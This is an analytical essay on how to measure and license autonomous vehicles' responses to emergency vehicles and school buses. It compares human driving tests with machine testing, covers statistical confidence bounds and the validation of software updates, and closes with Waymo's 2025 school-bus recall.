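People disagree about how much weight such incidents deserve. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued after the IIHS study that the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive). He is right about crashes, where those data exist. For blocked ambulances, dismissing videos and complaints would discard most of the public evidence, because federal crash reports leave out events without a collision.

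The failure rate can't be calculated, because neither the number of encounters nor the number of failures is available. At one encounter per 100 miles, Waymo's cars had met about 2.2 million active emergency vehicles by the end of March 2026. If TechCrunch's six incidents were the only failures, the rate would be about one in 370,000. But those were only the known cases in which somebody had to take control of the car. If there were 100 failures for each one TechCrunch found, the rate would be one in 3,700. Most of the encounters probably also required no response from the car, for instance because the ambulance was on the other side of a divided road. If only one in 10 required a response, the rate would rise to about one in 370 of those encounters.

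A growing fleet can also make performance seem to worsen when the failure rate is constant. San Francisco and Austin officials have told regulators that Waymo's performance is getting worse. The company had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and 37% of its total through June 2026 came in the first six months of 2026. Even with no change in the software, about 37% of its incidents should have come in those months too. The officials could still be right, since they also describe changes in how the cars behave, but showing this would require the number of incidents per encounter with an emergency vehicle in both periods.

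Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes the 50,000 figure, which covers only California, to a Waymo spokesperson. The site says that AI models write its articles, so the number needs confirmation, but it is plausible. California accounts for 55% of Waymo's driverless miles, or roughly 2.1 million a week in early 2026, which would mean one encounter every 43 miles. That is more frequent than Waymo's 2023 estimate, as one might expect on the dense streets of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

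If the figure is right, Waymo could quickly collect enough encounters to measure its own failure rate. Its cars in California would complete 30,000 in about four days. If the cars handled all of them correctly and the encounters were independent, that would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, though people would need far longer than four days to check the recordings. The public can't calculate the rate unless companies disclose more data. The senators have asked NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage and every case of interference with an emergency vehicle, but those reports would still not include the number of encounters.

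Human drivers also block ambulances. Morrison noted that they can be fined or jailed for it, but police tickets cover only the cases an officer sees and decides to pursue. Without the same measurement for human drivers, it is unclear whether a robotaxi that fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters is better or worse than the average driver.

Fire departments could make the comparison without mileage data. Cameras on a city's fire engines could record every vehicle the engines pass and every vehicle that blocks them. If robotaxis were 2% of the vehicles passed but 10% of those that blocked an engine, they would block fire engines more than five times as often per encounter as human drivers do.

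## What does passing a driving test prove, for a person and for a machine?

Nearly every human driver who blocks a fire engine has passed a driving test. Most such tests evaluate eyesight, knowledge of traffic rules and physical driving skills, according to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, a University of Michigan press release. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) describes the road test in Ohio. The applicant steers around markers, and then drives while an examiner scores turns, starts, stops, reversing, signals, lane choice and following distance. Applicants fail if their error score on either part is 26 or more. None of the scored items concerns emergency vehicles, and an examiner could not easily arrange for one to appear during the test.

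### How little a short drive shows

A driving test is too short to measure an applicant's crash rate. Liu and colleagues put the human rate in Michigan at 3 crashes per million miles. If a test covers five miles, completing it without a crash rules out only rates above 0.6 per mile, or one crash every 1.7 miles, by the zero-failure bound. Showing that the applicant is no worse than the average driver would take a million miles without a crash, or 200,000 such tests.

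Even a very bad driver would usually complete a short driving test without crashing. Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles in the Michigan team's simulation. At that rate, it would complete five miles of similar traffic without a crash 98.5% of the time.

Examiners grade how a person drives instead of waiting for a crash. A five-mile drive includes dozens of turns, signals and gaps in traffic, and beginners make enough small errors for an examiner to count. But only data on other drivers can show how those errors relate to crashes.

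### How well the tests predict crashes

Most jurisdictions require a visual acuity of about 20/40 in the better eye, according to *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* (Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott, 2026). A person with 20/40 vision has to be 20 feet away to read a letter that someone with normal sight can read from 40 feet. Xu and colleagues call acuity a relatively poor predictor of crashes and suggest this is because an eye chart shows still, high-contrast letters, whereas a driver has to spot hazards anywhere in a changing scene.

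Nguyen, Di Tanna and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between vision impairment and vision-related interventions on crash risk*, reviewed 101 studies. Of the 28 that compared acuity with crashes, 19 found no link. The other measures of eyesight have a somewhat stronger relation to crashes, and failing the road test has a weaker one:

| Difference between drivers | Evidence | Relative crash rate | 95% interval |
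|---|---|---|---|
| Acuity of 20/40 or worse in both eyes | 5 studies pooled | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.43 |
| Poor contrast sensitivity | 2 studies pooled | 1.40 | 1.08 to 1.80 |
| Loss of part of the visual field in both eyes | 4 studies pooled | 1.51 | 1.23 to 1.85 |
| One more failed road test before passing | Ohio, first two months of driving | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.18 |

Drivers may still need good eyesight despite the weak link with acuity. The studies mostly compare drivers who see well enough, because licensing keeps many people with very poor acuity off the road and others avoid driving or give it up. To measure the eye test's effect, researchers would have to compare places or groups with and without it. *Vision screening of older drivers for preventing road traffic injuries and fatalities*, a review that looked for such comparisons among drivers aged 55 and over, found no study that met its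 criteria.

Hazard perception tests are closer to what a vision system has to do. A person watches videos of real traffic and clicks on each hazard as soon as it appears. According to *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, slow responses are associated with crashes both before and after the test. Noticing a hazard early also matters for a vision system in a car approaching a parked fire truck.

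Walshe and colleagues matched the licensing records of 136,643 Ohio applicants under 25 with police crash reports. Each additional failed attempt at the road test was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months after passing and 8% more in the first year. 30% of applicants failed at the first attempt, but 95% eventually received a licence, so the test delays people more often than it excludes them. The data cannot show how the remaining 5% would have driven.

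### Crashes after passing

People pass the driving test at the start of the most dangerous period of their driving lives. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that crash rates are low while learners drive under supervision, peak when they get a licence, and then fall quickly for about six months. The new drivers in Ohio had 29.6 crashes per 1,000 people in their first two months and 142.9 in their first year, so the monthly rate was roughly 30% higher in the first two months than in the following ten. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed new drivers over time in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* and found that their skill, thrill-seeking and feelings about being a driver all changed.

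Formal training has a less certain effect. Walshe and colleagues cite a 1983 trial in DeKalb County, Georgia. A later analysis credited the training with 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months, but the benefit did not last. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the plan for a new randomised trial with 999 learners, notes that the evidence of lower crash rates in states with mandatory training does not come from rigorous controlled studies.

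Many places therefore use graduated licensing. A learner first drives under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally without restrictions. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents with graduated licensing (95% interval 12% to 25%), though it rated the evidence as low quality. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* compares two earlier reviews. The newer one, of 34 studies, found fewer teenage crashes, while the older one, of seven studies, found no reduction.

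*Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites studies that link strong graduated licensing to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but more among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers wait to get licensed until the rules no longer apply to them. Ohio requires 24 hours of classes, 8 hours with an instructor, 50 hours of practice and a six-month permit only for applicants under 18.

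| Age when licensed in Ohio | Training and graduated rules | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 130.5 |

Walshe and colleagues found 19% fewer crashes among drivers licensed at 16 than among those licensed at 18, after adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test results. This is consistent with training reducing crashes, but people who wait may differ in other ways, and the study did not measure how far anyone drove. Drivers licensed at 21 to 24 had no required training and did about as well as those licensed at 16, so age itself must also matter. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) explain in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* that Australian rules typically cover all new drivers under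 25, so people there have less opportunity to avoid the rules by waiting.

### Why a short test is enough for people

Authorities accept a weak test because they already know a great deal about the people who take it. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. This applicant can see, knows the rules and can control a car in ordinary traffic.
2. People who can do these things can nearly always do the other things that driving requires, because they share the same faculties and have spent years around vehicles, pedestrians and sirens.
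3. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and authorities know how often they crash.
4. This applicant will therefore probably crash about as often as other new drivers.

A driving test directly shows only that a person knows the rules and can complete a simple course. London and Danks note in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that the test assumes this is enough to judge how the person will handle arbitrary traffic. Examiners don't check whether an applicant can recognise a fire truck, because almost every adult can, even if it is painted a colour they have never seen on a fire truck.

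How much a pass proves depends on how likely the driver was to be safe before the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of human applicants are safe enough to drive, and that 90% of the safe ones and 40% of the unsafe ones pass. A person who passes has a 98% chance of being safe. If an unfamiliar automated car takes the same test with the same pass rates, and the assessor starts with only 20% confidence that it is safe, a pass raises that to 36%.

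### Tests that machines have taken

Nevada gave a car something like a human road test in 2012. *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* describes the test using records that Harris obtained under freedom of information law. On 1 May, two officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles rode through Las Vegas in the back of a Toyota Prius, with one Google engineer in the driver's seat and another beside him. The car stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and coped with a weaving bicycle. It also stopped at a partly closed road, where the engineer had to take over, and it needed help with some turns. In all, Google's engineers took control twice in 22 km.

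Google had mapped the area, chosen the route and set limits on the roads and weather. The test included no roundabouts, and the head of the department wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant for something it said its vehicle could not yet do. That would be reasonable if the licence excluded roundabouts too. But Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts, and the officials never saw them do so.

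A person who needed the examiner to take the wheel twice would fail. But Nevada issued a licence for testing, so a learner's permit is a fairer comparison than a full licence. A 22 km drive gives almost no evidence of how often either a person or a machine will crash.

The University of Michigan's Driver Licensing Test is much more demanding. Liu and colleagues chose 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of crashes in city driving, and created between 33 and 84 cases of each. For the scenario where another car cuts in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers braked that hard, and the test leaves out cases that would require harder braking than any of those drivers managed. The car attempts each case three times and fails the case if it collides even once. If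 it fails one scenario, it fails the whole test.

Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios in simulation, according to the paper's abstract and table. (The introduction says eight, which is the number it failed.) It got through 499 of the 723 cases, and the results varied greatly between scenarios:

| Scenario | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
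| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| A pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| A vehicle stands at an angle in the road | 84 | 0 |

The pass mark is strict. A car that crashed at random in one run out of 1,000 would have only an 11% chance of completing all 2,169 runs without a crash. But the runs over-represent difficult cases and are not weighted, so a clean result would not give a crash rate per mile. The companion Driving Intelligence Test estimates that rate.

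None of the 14 scenarios includes an emergency vehicle. The closest to a parked fire truck is the scenario with a vehicle standing at an angle, which Autoware avoided every time. However, the simulation gave Autoware the vehicle's true position, so the result is not evidence that cameras would have detected it. On a real track, a Tesla using its own sensors passed all ten cases it attempted, five in each of two scenarios. The team intended only to show that the method works with real cars, and ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

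The test has since grown to roughly 50 tests with hundreds of scenarios. Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire write in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test* that several commercial systems have taken the test, and that it exposed faults that required software changes. They do not name the systems or publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the faults were.

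Liu wants the federal government to require such a test. He told Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, that it should be "small cake" for a company ready to deploy its cars widely, and he accepted that no test could prevent every crash. His claim is modest and sound, because failing an easy case is far more informative than passing one. In one case the team rated low-risk, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, and Autoware braked too late and too gently to avoid a collision. An authority could withhold a licence because of that collision alone, without needing statistics.

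Others value an exam partly because the public understands it. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) proposed certification in stages, as for pilots, with outside review to improve public trust. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. The drawback of this familiarity is that people may assume a pass means the same for a car as it does for a new human driver.

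### Where the reasoning fails for a network

A person who has one ability generally has related ones, but a network may not. Someone who can pick out a delivery truck at 100 metres can also pick out an ambulance, because both tasks use the same eyes. The best research detector that Ma and colleagues tested was far worse at detecting emergency vehicles than trucks.

Software that predicts what other road users will do can also succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit one in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a failure to recognise the pedestrian's intention. An examiner who had watched a human applicant stop for 50 pedestrians at crosswalks would not think to check whether the applicant would also stop for one in the middle of the block.

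A network can give the right answers for reasons that hold only during the test. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose every fire truck in the training and test images is red. A network that has learned to respond to large red vehicles will pass, but it will then miss a yellow fire truck and mistake a red delivery lorry for one. Aurora's early networks, which mistook brake lights and reflections of the sun for emergency beacons, had probably learned a similar shortcut.

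A network may recognise fire trucks by a cue such as their red paint or flashing beacons, and more test images from the same fire department would not reveal this. Testers need images that show the cue or the truck without the other, such as yellow fire trucks, red lorries, and fire trucks with their beacons off. They can do this only for cues they have thought of, and a network may rely on something that no person would notice, such as the texture of the road outside fire stations.

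Human learners take shortcuts, such as practising on the roads around the test centre, but a learner who has memorised the route still has ordinary human eyesight on other roads. A developer who knows the test scenarios in advance can adjust the software until it passes them, but this doesn't guarantee that it improves on others. An examiner should therefore vary the scenarios and keep some secret.

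A new machine has no equivalent to the long record of licensed human drivers. Waymo's driverless miles are little evidence of how a competitor's first model will drive, because that model has different sensors and a different network.

### One test for every copy

A machine is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Ohio had to test each applicant separately, but cars with the same hardware and software share the same network, so one examination can cover all of them, apart from individual defects such as a misaligned camera. An authority can therefore include thousands of encounters in the examination, which would be impractical for each human applicant.

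The miles driven by all the cars also count towards a single record. A million miles without a crash is a longer record than most people could build in a lifetime, but Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two days.

The same uniformity makes a mistaken pass more dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 drivers who pass the human test cannot recognise a fire truck at night. Among 10,000 licensed drivers, about 10 have that fault. If 10,000 cars share one network, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that it passed with the same fault, the expected number of faulty cars is also 10, but the actual number is either none or all 10,000. If a fire department repainted its trucks, every robotaxi in the city could start failing to recognise them on the same day.

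A city can tolerate ten bad drivers more easily than a small chance that 10,000 copies of a network all drive badly, which is a good reason to give the network a harder test than a person gets. However, a developer can fix every copy with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

### Should machines have learner's permits?

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) supported licensing tests for machines but opposed most graduated licensing. Their arguments for a test included differences between manufacturers, poor sensing in bad weather, imperfect driving even in good weather, and trouble with visual patterns such as flooded roads or downed power lines. They also expected the cars to face rare ethical dilemmas.

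They opposed graduated licensing because a teenager who drives by day for six months becomes a better driver in general, whereas a car that lacks the hardware or software for snow gains nothing from driving in good weather. They allowed one exception. If a manufacturer chose to exclude night driving and snow, its cars could get a provisional licence by passing a test for the remaining conditions. The cars would get a full licence after an upgrade and a second, unrestricted test. Today's approvals by operating domain closely resemble this exception.

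Fortune (2015) noted that machine learning could change the argument, and it does in part. A company can train its next network on recordings from daytime driving, and some of what that network learns may help at night. But the improvement comes in a new version of the software, which someone still has to test at night.

A bigger weakness of Sivak and Schoettle's objection is that it applies to only one of graduated licensing's two purposes, which is letting beginners learn. The other is to keep them away from the most dangerous conditions while their risk is highest. Walshe and colleagues attribute the benefits of graduated licensing to this reduced exposure, which comes from later licensing and limits such as those on night driving. Limiting exposure also makes sense for a machine that learns nothing from its miles, because the authority can use those miles to learn about the machine. If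 only 50 copies of a car are allowed on the road at first, and only in daylight, a hidden fault can do less harm before somebody finds it.

London and Danks base their proposal on this idea and model it on the approval of new drugs. A developer would first use simulation and controlled tracks to find the conditions in which the system fails. The system would then drive on real roads under monitoring, from easy conditions to hard ones, followed by a longer period of close monitoring to measure its reliability. Approval would cover the car together with its intended use. A delivery truck approved for a few fixed routes would need a new evaluation before it could deliver to any address in a city, even with identical hardware and software.

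London and Danks argue that a fixed pass-or-fail standard works for brakes because engineers know in advance when the brakes will operate. An automated car also has to work out what kind of situation it is in and which rules apply there. An ambulance with flashing lights, for example, changes what every car nearby ought to do. London and Danks list seven questions that a conventional standard takes as settled, such as whether the sensors can reliably detect the features that identify a situation. They cite the engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner in support.

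They also call a claim like "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative if it omits where and in what conditions the car drove, and cite the engineer Missy Cummings on the same point. At Michigan's crash rate, an average human driver would have about six crashes over that distance, so the clean record is some evidence of safe driving. But if all the miles were on quiet suburban roads by day, it shows very little about how the car handles fire trucks at night.

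### Can a record justify relying on a system nobody can explain?

Authorities license people without knowing in detail how their brains recognise a fire truck. Some philosophers hold that a good enough record can justify relying on a machine in the same way. Their view is a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it in 2018 to computer simulations too complex for a person to follow. They ask for more evidence of reliability than a count of correct answers, including checks on the software, expert judgement and the history of earlier successes and failures.

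Alex John London, who co-wrote the proposal for staged approval, made a similar argument about medical AI in 2019, concluding that carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many convincing explanations in medicine have turned out to be false. Saripalli applies the comparison with drugs to cars in *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*. He would give human drivers and driving software the same scenarios over many trials, and certify any car that does at least as well as the people.

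Critics reply that a record supports predictions only about cases that resemble those already tested. Doctors can learn something about the next patient from a drug trial because they already know from biology that human bodies are alike. Nobody knows in advance which objects a network will treat as alike. A person sees a yellow fire truck and a red one as nearly the same object, but the network may process them quite differently. If engineers could show that the network relies on the beacons and the ladder, they would have reason to expect it to recognise both.

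Such an explanation is useful only if it is true. Some software highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, but a highlighted ladder does not prove that the network would recognise the truck from its ladder alone. A reliabilist can fairly ask how often the explanation method's predictions have been correct. The best way to check the explanation is to test the network again with the ladder hidden and see whether its answer changes.

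Other critics ask for a structured safety case instead of an account of the network's inner workings. A safety case is a written argument that breaks the claim that a car is safe into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. According to Liu and colleagues, UL 4600 provides methods for assessing one. For fire trucks, the smaller claims might be that:

- the network fails to recognise fewer than 1 in 1,000 in each listed condition
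- the test included liveries from every fire department in the operating domain
- a separate monitor brakes for any large object that the network overlooks
- the company finds and investigates every failure on the road

An assessor can challenge each claim separately. If the monitor also ignores stationary objects at high speed, the third claim fails, even if the car has never hit a fire truck. A driving test would probably not uncover that weakness. The developer usually writes the safety case and may leave out the hazard that matters, so it needs a competent, independent reader.

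The two sides are closer than they appear, since most claims in a safety case rest on test records, and Durán and Formanek accept evidence besides success rates. They still disagree about whether an excellent record is enough by itself. It nearly is for injury crashes as a whole, where Waymo's 82% reduction would be good evidence even if nobody understood the software. But the record is too short for rare cases such as a fire truck in smoke. After 50 such encounters without a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 6%, so a reliabilist would have no more reason than anyone else to rely on the car in that situation.

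### Whose failure rate, and in which conditions?

Anyone arguing from a record also has to choose which record to use. A woman who gets her first licence at 18 and lives in one of Ohio's best-off neighbourhoods belongs to three groups with different crash rates. In their first year, new drivers aged 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000, female drivers under 25 had 143, and young drivers in the best-off tenth of neighbourhoods had 98. All three rates are correct, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

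The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For rare objects, the statistics quickly become unreliable as the class gets narrower. Suppose a fleet fails in 3 of 30,000 encounters with emergency vehicles, and all three failures involve fire trucks on rainy nights:

| Class of encounter | Encounters | Failures | Observed rate | Upper confidence bound |
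|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency vehicles | 30,000 | 3 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fire trucks at night | 800 | 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Fire trucks on rainy nights | 20 | 3 | 15% | 34% |

The developer could cite the first row, while a fire chief worried about the system could cite the last. The last row may overstate the failure rate, because any three failures have something in common, and a class defined afterwards to fit them will always show a high rate. The usual safeguard is to define the classes before the test. An authority should choose conditions that could plausibly cause failures, such as flashing beacons in the dark. Choosing them well requires some understanding of why the system fails, so even someone who judges the system by its record alone needs a partial explanation of its failures.

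The human standard is also unclear, since "as safe as a licensed driver" could mean as safe as an average driver, a sober and experienced one, or someone who passed the test yesterday. Cars that only matched newly licensed 18-year-olds in Ohio would have about 180 crashes per 1,000 cars in their first year. The teenagers would improve within months, but the cars would not improve until their maker changed the software.

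## What must a changed or failed system show before it is licensed again?

Most people pass a driving test once and keep the licence for decades unless the authorities have a reason to reassess them. In Great Britain, a court must ban anyone it convicts of dangerous driving for at least a year and order an extended test, which takes roughly 70 minutes instead of 40. A new driver who collects six penalty points within two years of passing loses the licence and has to retake the theory and practical tests. Illness leads to a medical review. Somebody with epilepsy generally has to go a year without a seizure before driving a car, and ten years without a seizure or medication before driving a lorry or a bus. Drivers over 70 only have to renew every three years by declaring that they are fit.

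The seizure rule is the closest human counterpart to a run of clean encounters. By the zero-failure bound, a year without a seizure only rules out an average rate above three a year. British medical guidance is much stricter, accepting a seizure risk of about 20% a year for car drivers and 2% for lorry drivers. Doctors can estimate whether a patient meets these limits because they have followed thousands of others and know how the risk falls as the seizure-free period gets longer, but no one has comparable data on repaired networks.

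The evidence that retesting older drivers prevents crashes is mixed. Grabowski, Campbell and Morrisey (2004) compared American states' licensing rules in *Elderly Licensure Laws and Motor Vehicle Fatalities*. Drivers aged 85 and over had a 17% lower rate of fatal crashes where they had to renew in person, but vision tests, road tests and more frequent renewal showed no separate benefit. Siren and Meng (2012) studied Denmark's memory and reasoning test for older drivers in *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits* and found no fall in fatal crashes among these drivers. More older people died as pedestrians and cyclists, perhaps because some had stopped driving.

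Acting on a known problem seems to work better. In *Physicians' Warnings for Unfit Drivers and the Risk of Trauma from Road Crashes* (2012), Redelmeier, Yarnell and colleagues followed Ontario patients whose doctors had warned them that they might be unfit to drive. The patients' rate of serious crashes as drivers fell by about 45% over the next year. Some of them probably avoided crashes just by driving less.

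### What a change does to the old evidence

An automated driving system also needs a new examination when something about it changes, but each kind of change invalidates different evidence.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New software, same sensors | Old recordings, exposure figures | The new version's results on the recordings, and fresh encounters |
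| New camera or lidar | Exposure figures | The recordings themselves |
| New city | Failure rates by condition, if conditions there are equally hard | Exposure, and tests with local liveries and sirens |
| Known failure | Earlier encounters, with the failure included | The cause, and more encounters of the same kind |

New software is by far the most common of these. Retraining a network weakens earlier evidence because the same adjustable numbers contribute to every answer. If engineers retrain a network on yellow fire trucks that it missed, it may start to label yellow tow trucks as fire trucks. If the new pictures were all taken in daylight, it may get worse at night.

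*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) defines a "negative flip" as a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Such flips occur even when average accuracy rises. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 ambulances and 100 fire trucks, the old version might fail on 20 ambulances and one fire truck, and the retrained version on eight ambulances and five fire trucks. Total failures would drop from 21 to 13, but the failure rate on fire trucks would rise from 1% to 5%.

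### How much of the record carries over

Repeating the whole validation after every update is the safest rule, but almost no developer could follow it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues complain that direct road testing makes a design rigid, because changing most modules would "in principle" require validating everything again. Their separate count of obstacles avoids part of that work. After updating the detector, the developer keeps the count and replays recorded obstacles to measure the new miss rate. Replaying recordings saves time, because driving far enough to encounter the necessary number of new obstacles would take longer than testing the whole car directly.

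Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) ask what the old system's record is worth in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. They combine that record with the assessor's confidence that the replacement is an improvement, and they warn that engineers' usual reasoning about replacements can be too optimistic. Elementary probability shows why:

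confidence in the new version ≥ confidence in the old version + confidence that the new one is no worse − 1

An assessor who is 95% confident that the old version met its limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse can count on only 85% confidence that the new one meets the limit. After three updates in a row without further testing, with 90% confidence in each, the guaranteed confidence falls to 65%. With 99% confidence in each, it is still 92%.

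The developer's own release history might provide that confidence. If careful tests had found none of 29 comparable updates worse than its predecessor, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a bad update would be about 10%. That bound offers little reassurance when a company updates its fleet every few weeks.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider what happens once the new version is on the road. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* puts into mathematics the common practice of starting small and expanding after a period without accidents. In a simple version of the calculation, the assessor has confidence θ that the new version is free of a certain fault. If it does have the fault, it fails at an unknown rate λ. After n encounters without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next m is

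(1 − θ) × (e^(−λn) − e^(−λ(n+m))) / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λn))

The assessor then uses whichever λ makes this chance largest. With θ at 90% and 1,000 clean encounters, the chance of a failure is at most 0.4% in the next 100 encounters, 2.6% in the next 1,000 and 7.3% in the next 10,000. These limits support releasing an update to a few cars and expanding in small steps. They also depend heavily on θ, the starting confidence. If θ is 50%, the limit for the next 1,000 encounters is 17%, and if it is zero, the clean record provides no guarantee.

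The calculation suits a specific fault that engineers can rule out by other means, such as a bad rule in the planner. A learned classifier will always make some errors, so engineers still have to measure its error rate.

Using the record also requires knowing which software version drove which miles. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) analysed occasions when test drivers in San Francisco took over from a Waymo. The paper had no information about software versions and had to assume that updates reached all the cars together. Takeovers that the company attributed to software faults became clearly less frequent after about six months. Takeovers it attributed to perception did not, and their rate per mile rose among cars with more than 18,000 miles. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether an update made perception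 worse or the cars moved to harder streets. An authority could solve this by requiring the version number with every reported failure and every mile.

### Proving a repair

Suppose the old version missed one fire truck in 50, and engineers have repaired it. If the repair had achieved nothing, the chance of 149 clean encounters in a row would be

0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

so 149 clean encounters show an improvement at 95% confidence. They show nothing about its size. A tenfold improvement means a rate below 1 in 500, and demonstrating that takes about 1,500 clean encounters. If the new version fails once, the smaller test needs 236 encounters instead of 149.

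The figure of 149 is correct only if the old miss rate is known exactly. If "one in 50" comes from three misses in 150 encounters, the old version's true miss rate may be lower. With that sample, a direct comparison of the two versions requires the new one to complete 256 encounters without a miss.

Recordings on which the old version failed can test the new one only if the engineers did not use them for the repair. Engineers retrain a network until it gets the cases used for the repair right, so success on those cases is a condition of release rather than evidence that the repair worked. They therefore have to set some failures aside beforehand, dividing the recordings by vehicle or by incident. If alternate frames of one fire truck were split between the training set and the test set, the network could pass by memorising the truck.

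If the new version correctly handles all 29 of a set of 29 held-out failures, we can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the old failures are gone. An old version that failed once in 50 encounters needs about 1,450 encounters to produce 29 failures, so collecting them takes nearly as much effort as collecting the 1,500 clean encounters. But the fleet has often collected them already, while the old version was in service. This test can't detect negative flips, because it includes only encounters that the old version got wrong.

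### Running both versions on the same recordings

Replaying the same recordings through both versions shows which failures the update fixed and which it introduced. Encounters on which both versions succeed or both fail don't show which is better, so the comparison uses only the rest. If the update made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded in any of these. McNemar's test checks whether the results differ from that even split by more than chance would explain.

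| 2,500 recorded encounters | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 2,445 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 35 |

In this invented example, failures fall from 50 to 40. The two versions differ on 20 encounters, and the new one succeeds on 15 of them. If the versions were equally reliable, a result at least that good would arise by chance only 2% of the time. If testers had instead run each version on a separate set of 2,500 encounters and found 50 and 40 failures, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

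Paired testing also saves labels. Engineers can replay a million unlabelled encounters and send people only those on which the versions give different answers. The new failure rate is then

new rate = old rate − share fixed + share newly broken

Testers can calculate both shares from the disagreements alone, but they still need another source for the old error rate, and the disagreements don't include the 35 shared failures in the table. Testers should also examine each of the five flips. If all five are fire trucks at night, the authority has a reason to refuse the update even though it is better on average.

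An archive becomes a less reliable test the more often it is used. If a developer tries 20 versions, none of them an improvement, on a test that wrongly passes 5% of such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Somebody outside the development team should therefore keep part of the archive secret, and each release needs to be tested on some new encounters as well. New cameras are harder to test because the archive contains only what the old ones recorded. The best substitute is to mount both sets of sensors on the same cars for a while.

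### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. The company described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

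The system could make this mistake only after correctly classifying the bus as a priority vehicle, so the fault was not a missed detection or a misclassification. The August release would have passed separate tests of the vision network and the older feature.

Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car received the update between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 2 December, two weeks after the last car was updated, it decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA, the federal regulator, had opened an investigation on 17 October after a single incident. It correctly reasoned that, with the cars driving about two million miles a week, "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

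The violations continued. In a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). The total had reached 24 by the middle of January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Allowing for holidays, that is 19 in about 13 school weeks, then five in about five weeks. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 30% chance of so few violations in the second period. The Austin counts alone therefore could not show that the repair had worked, although Waymo spoke of "material improvement" that month (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo may have had better evidence, because it knew how many buses its cars had met.

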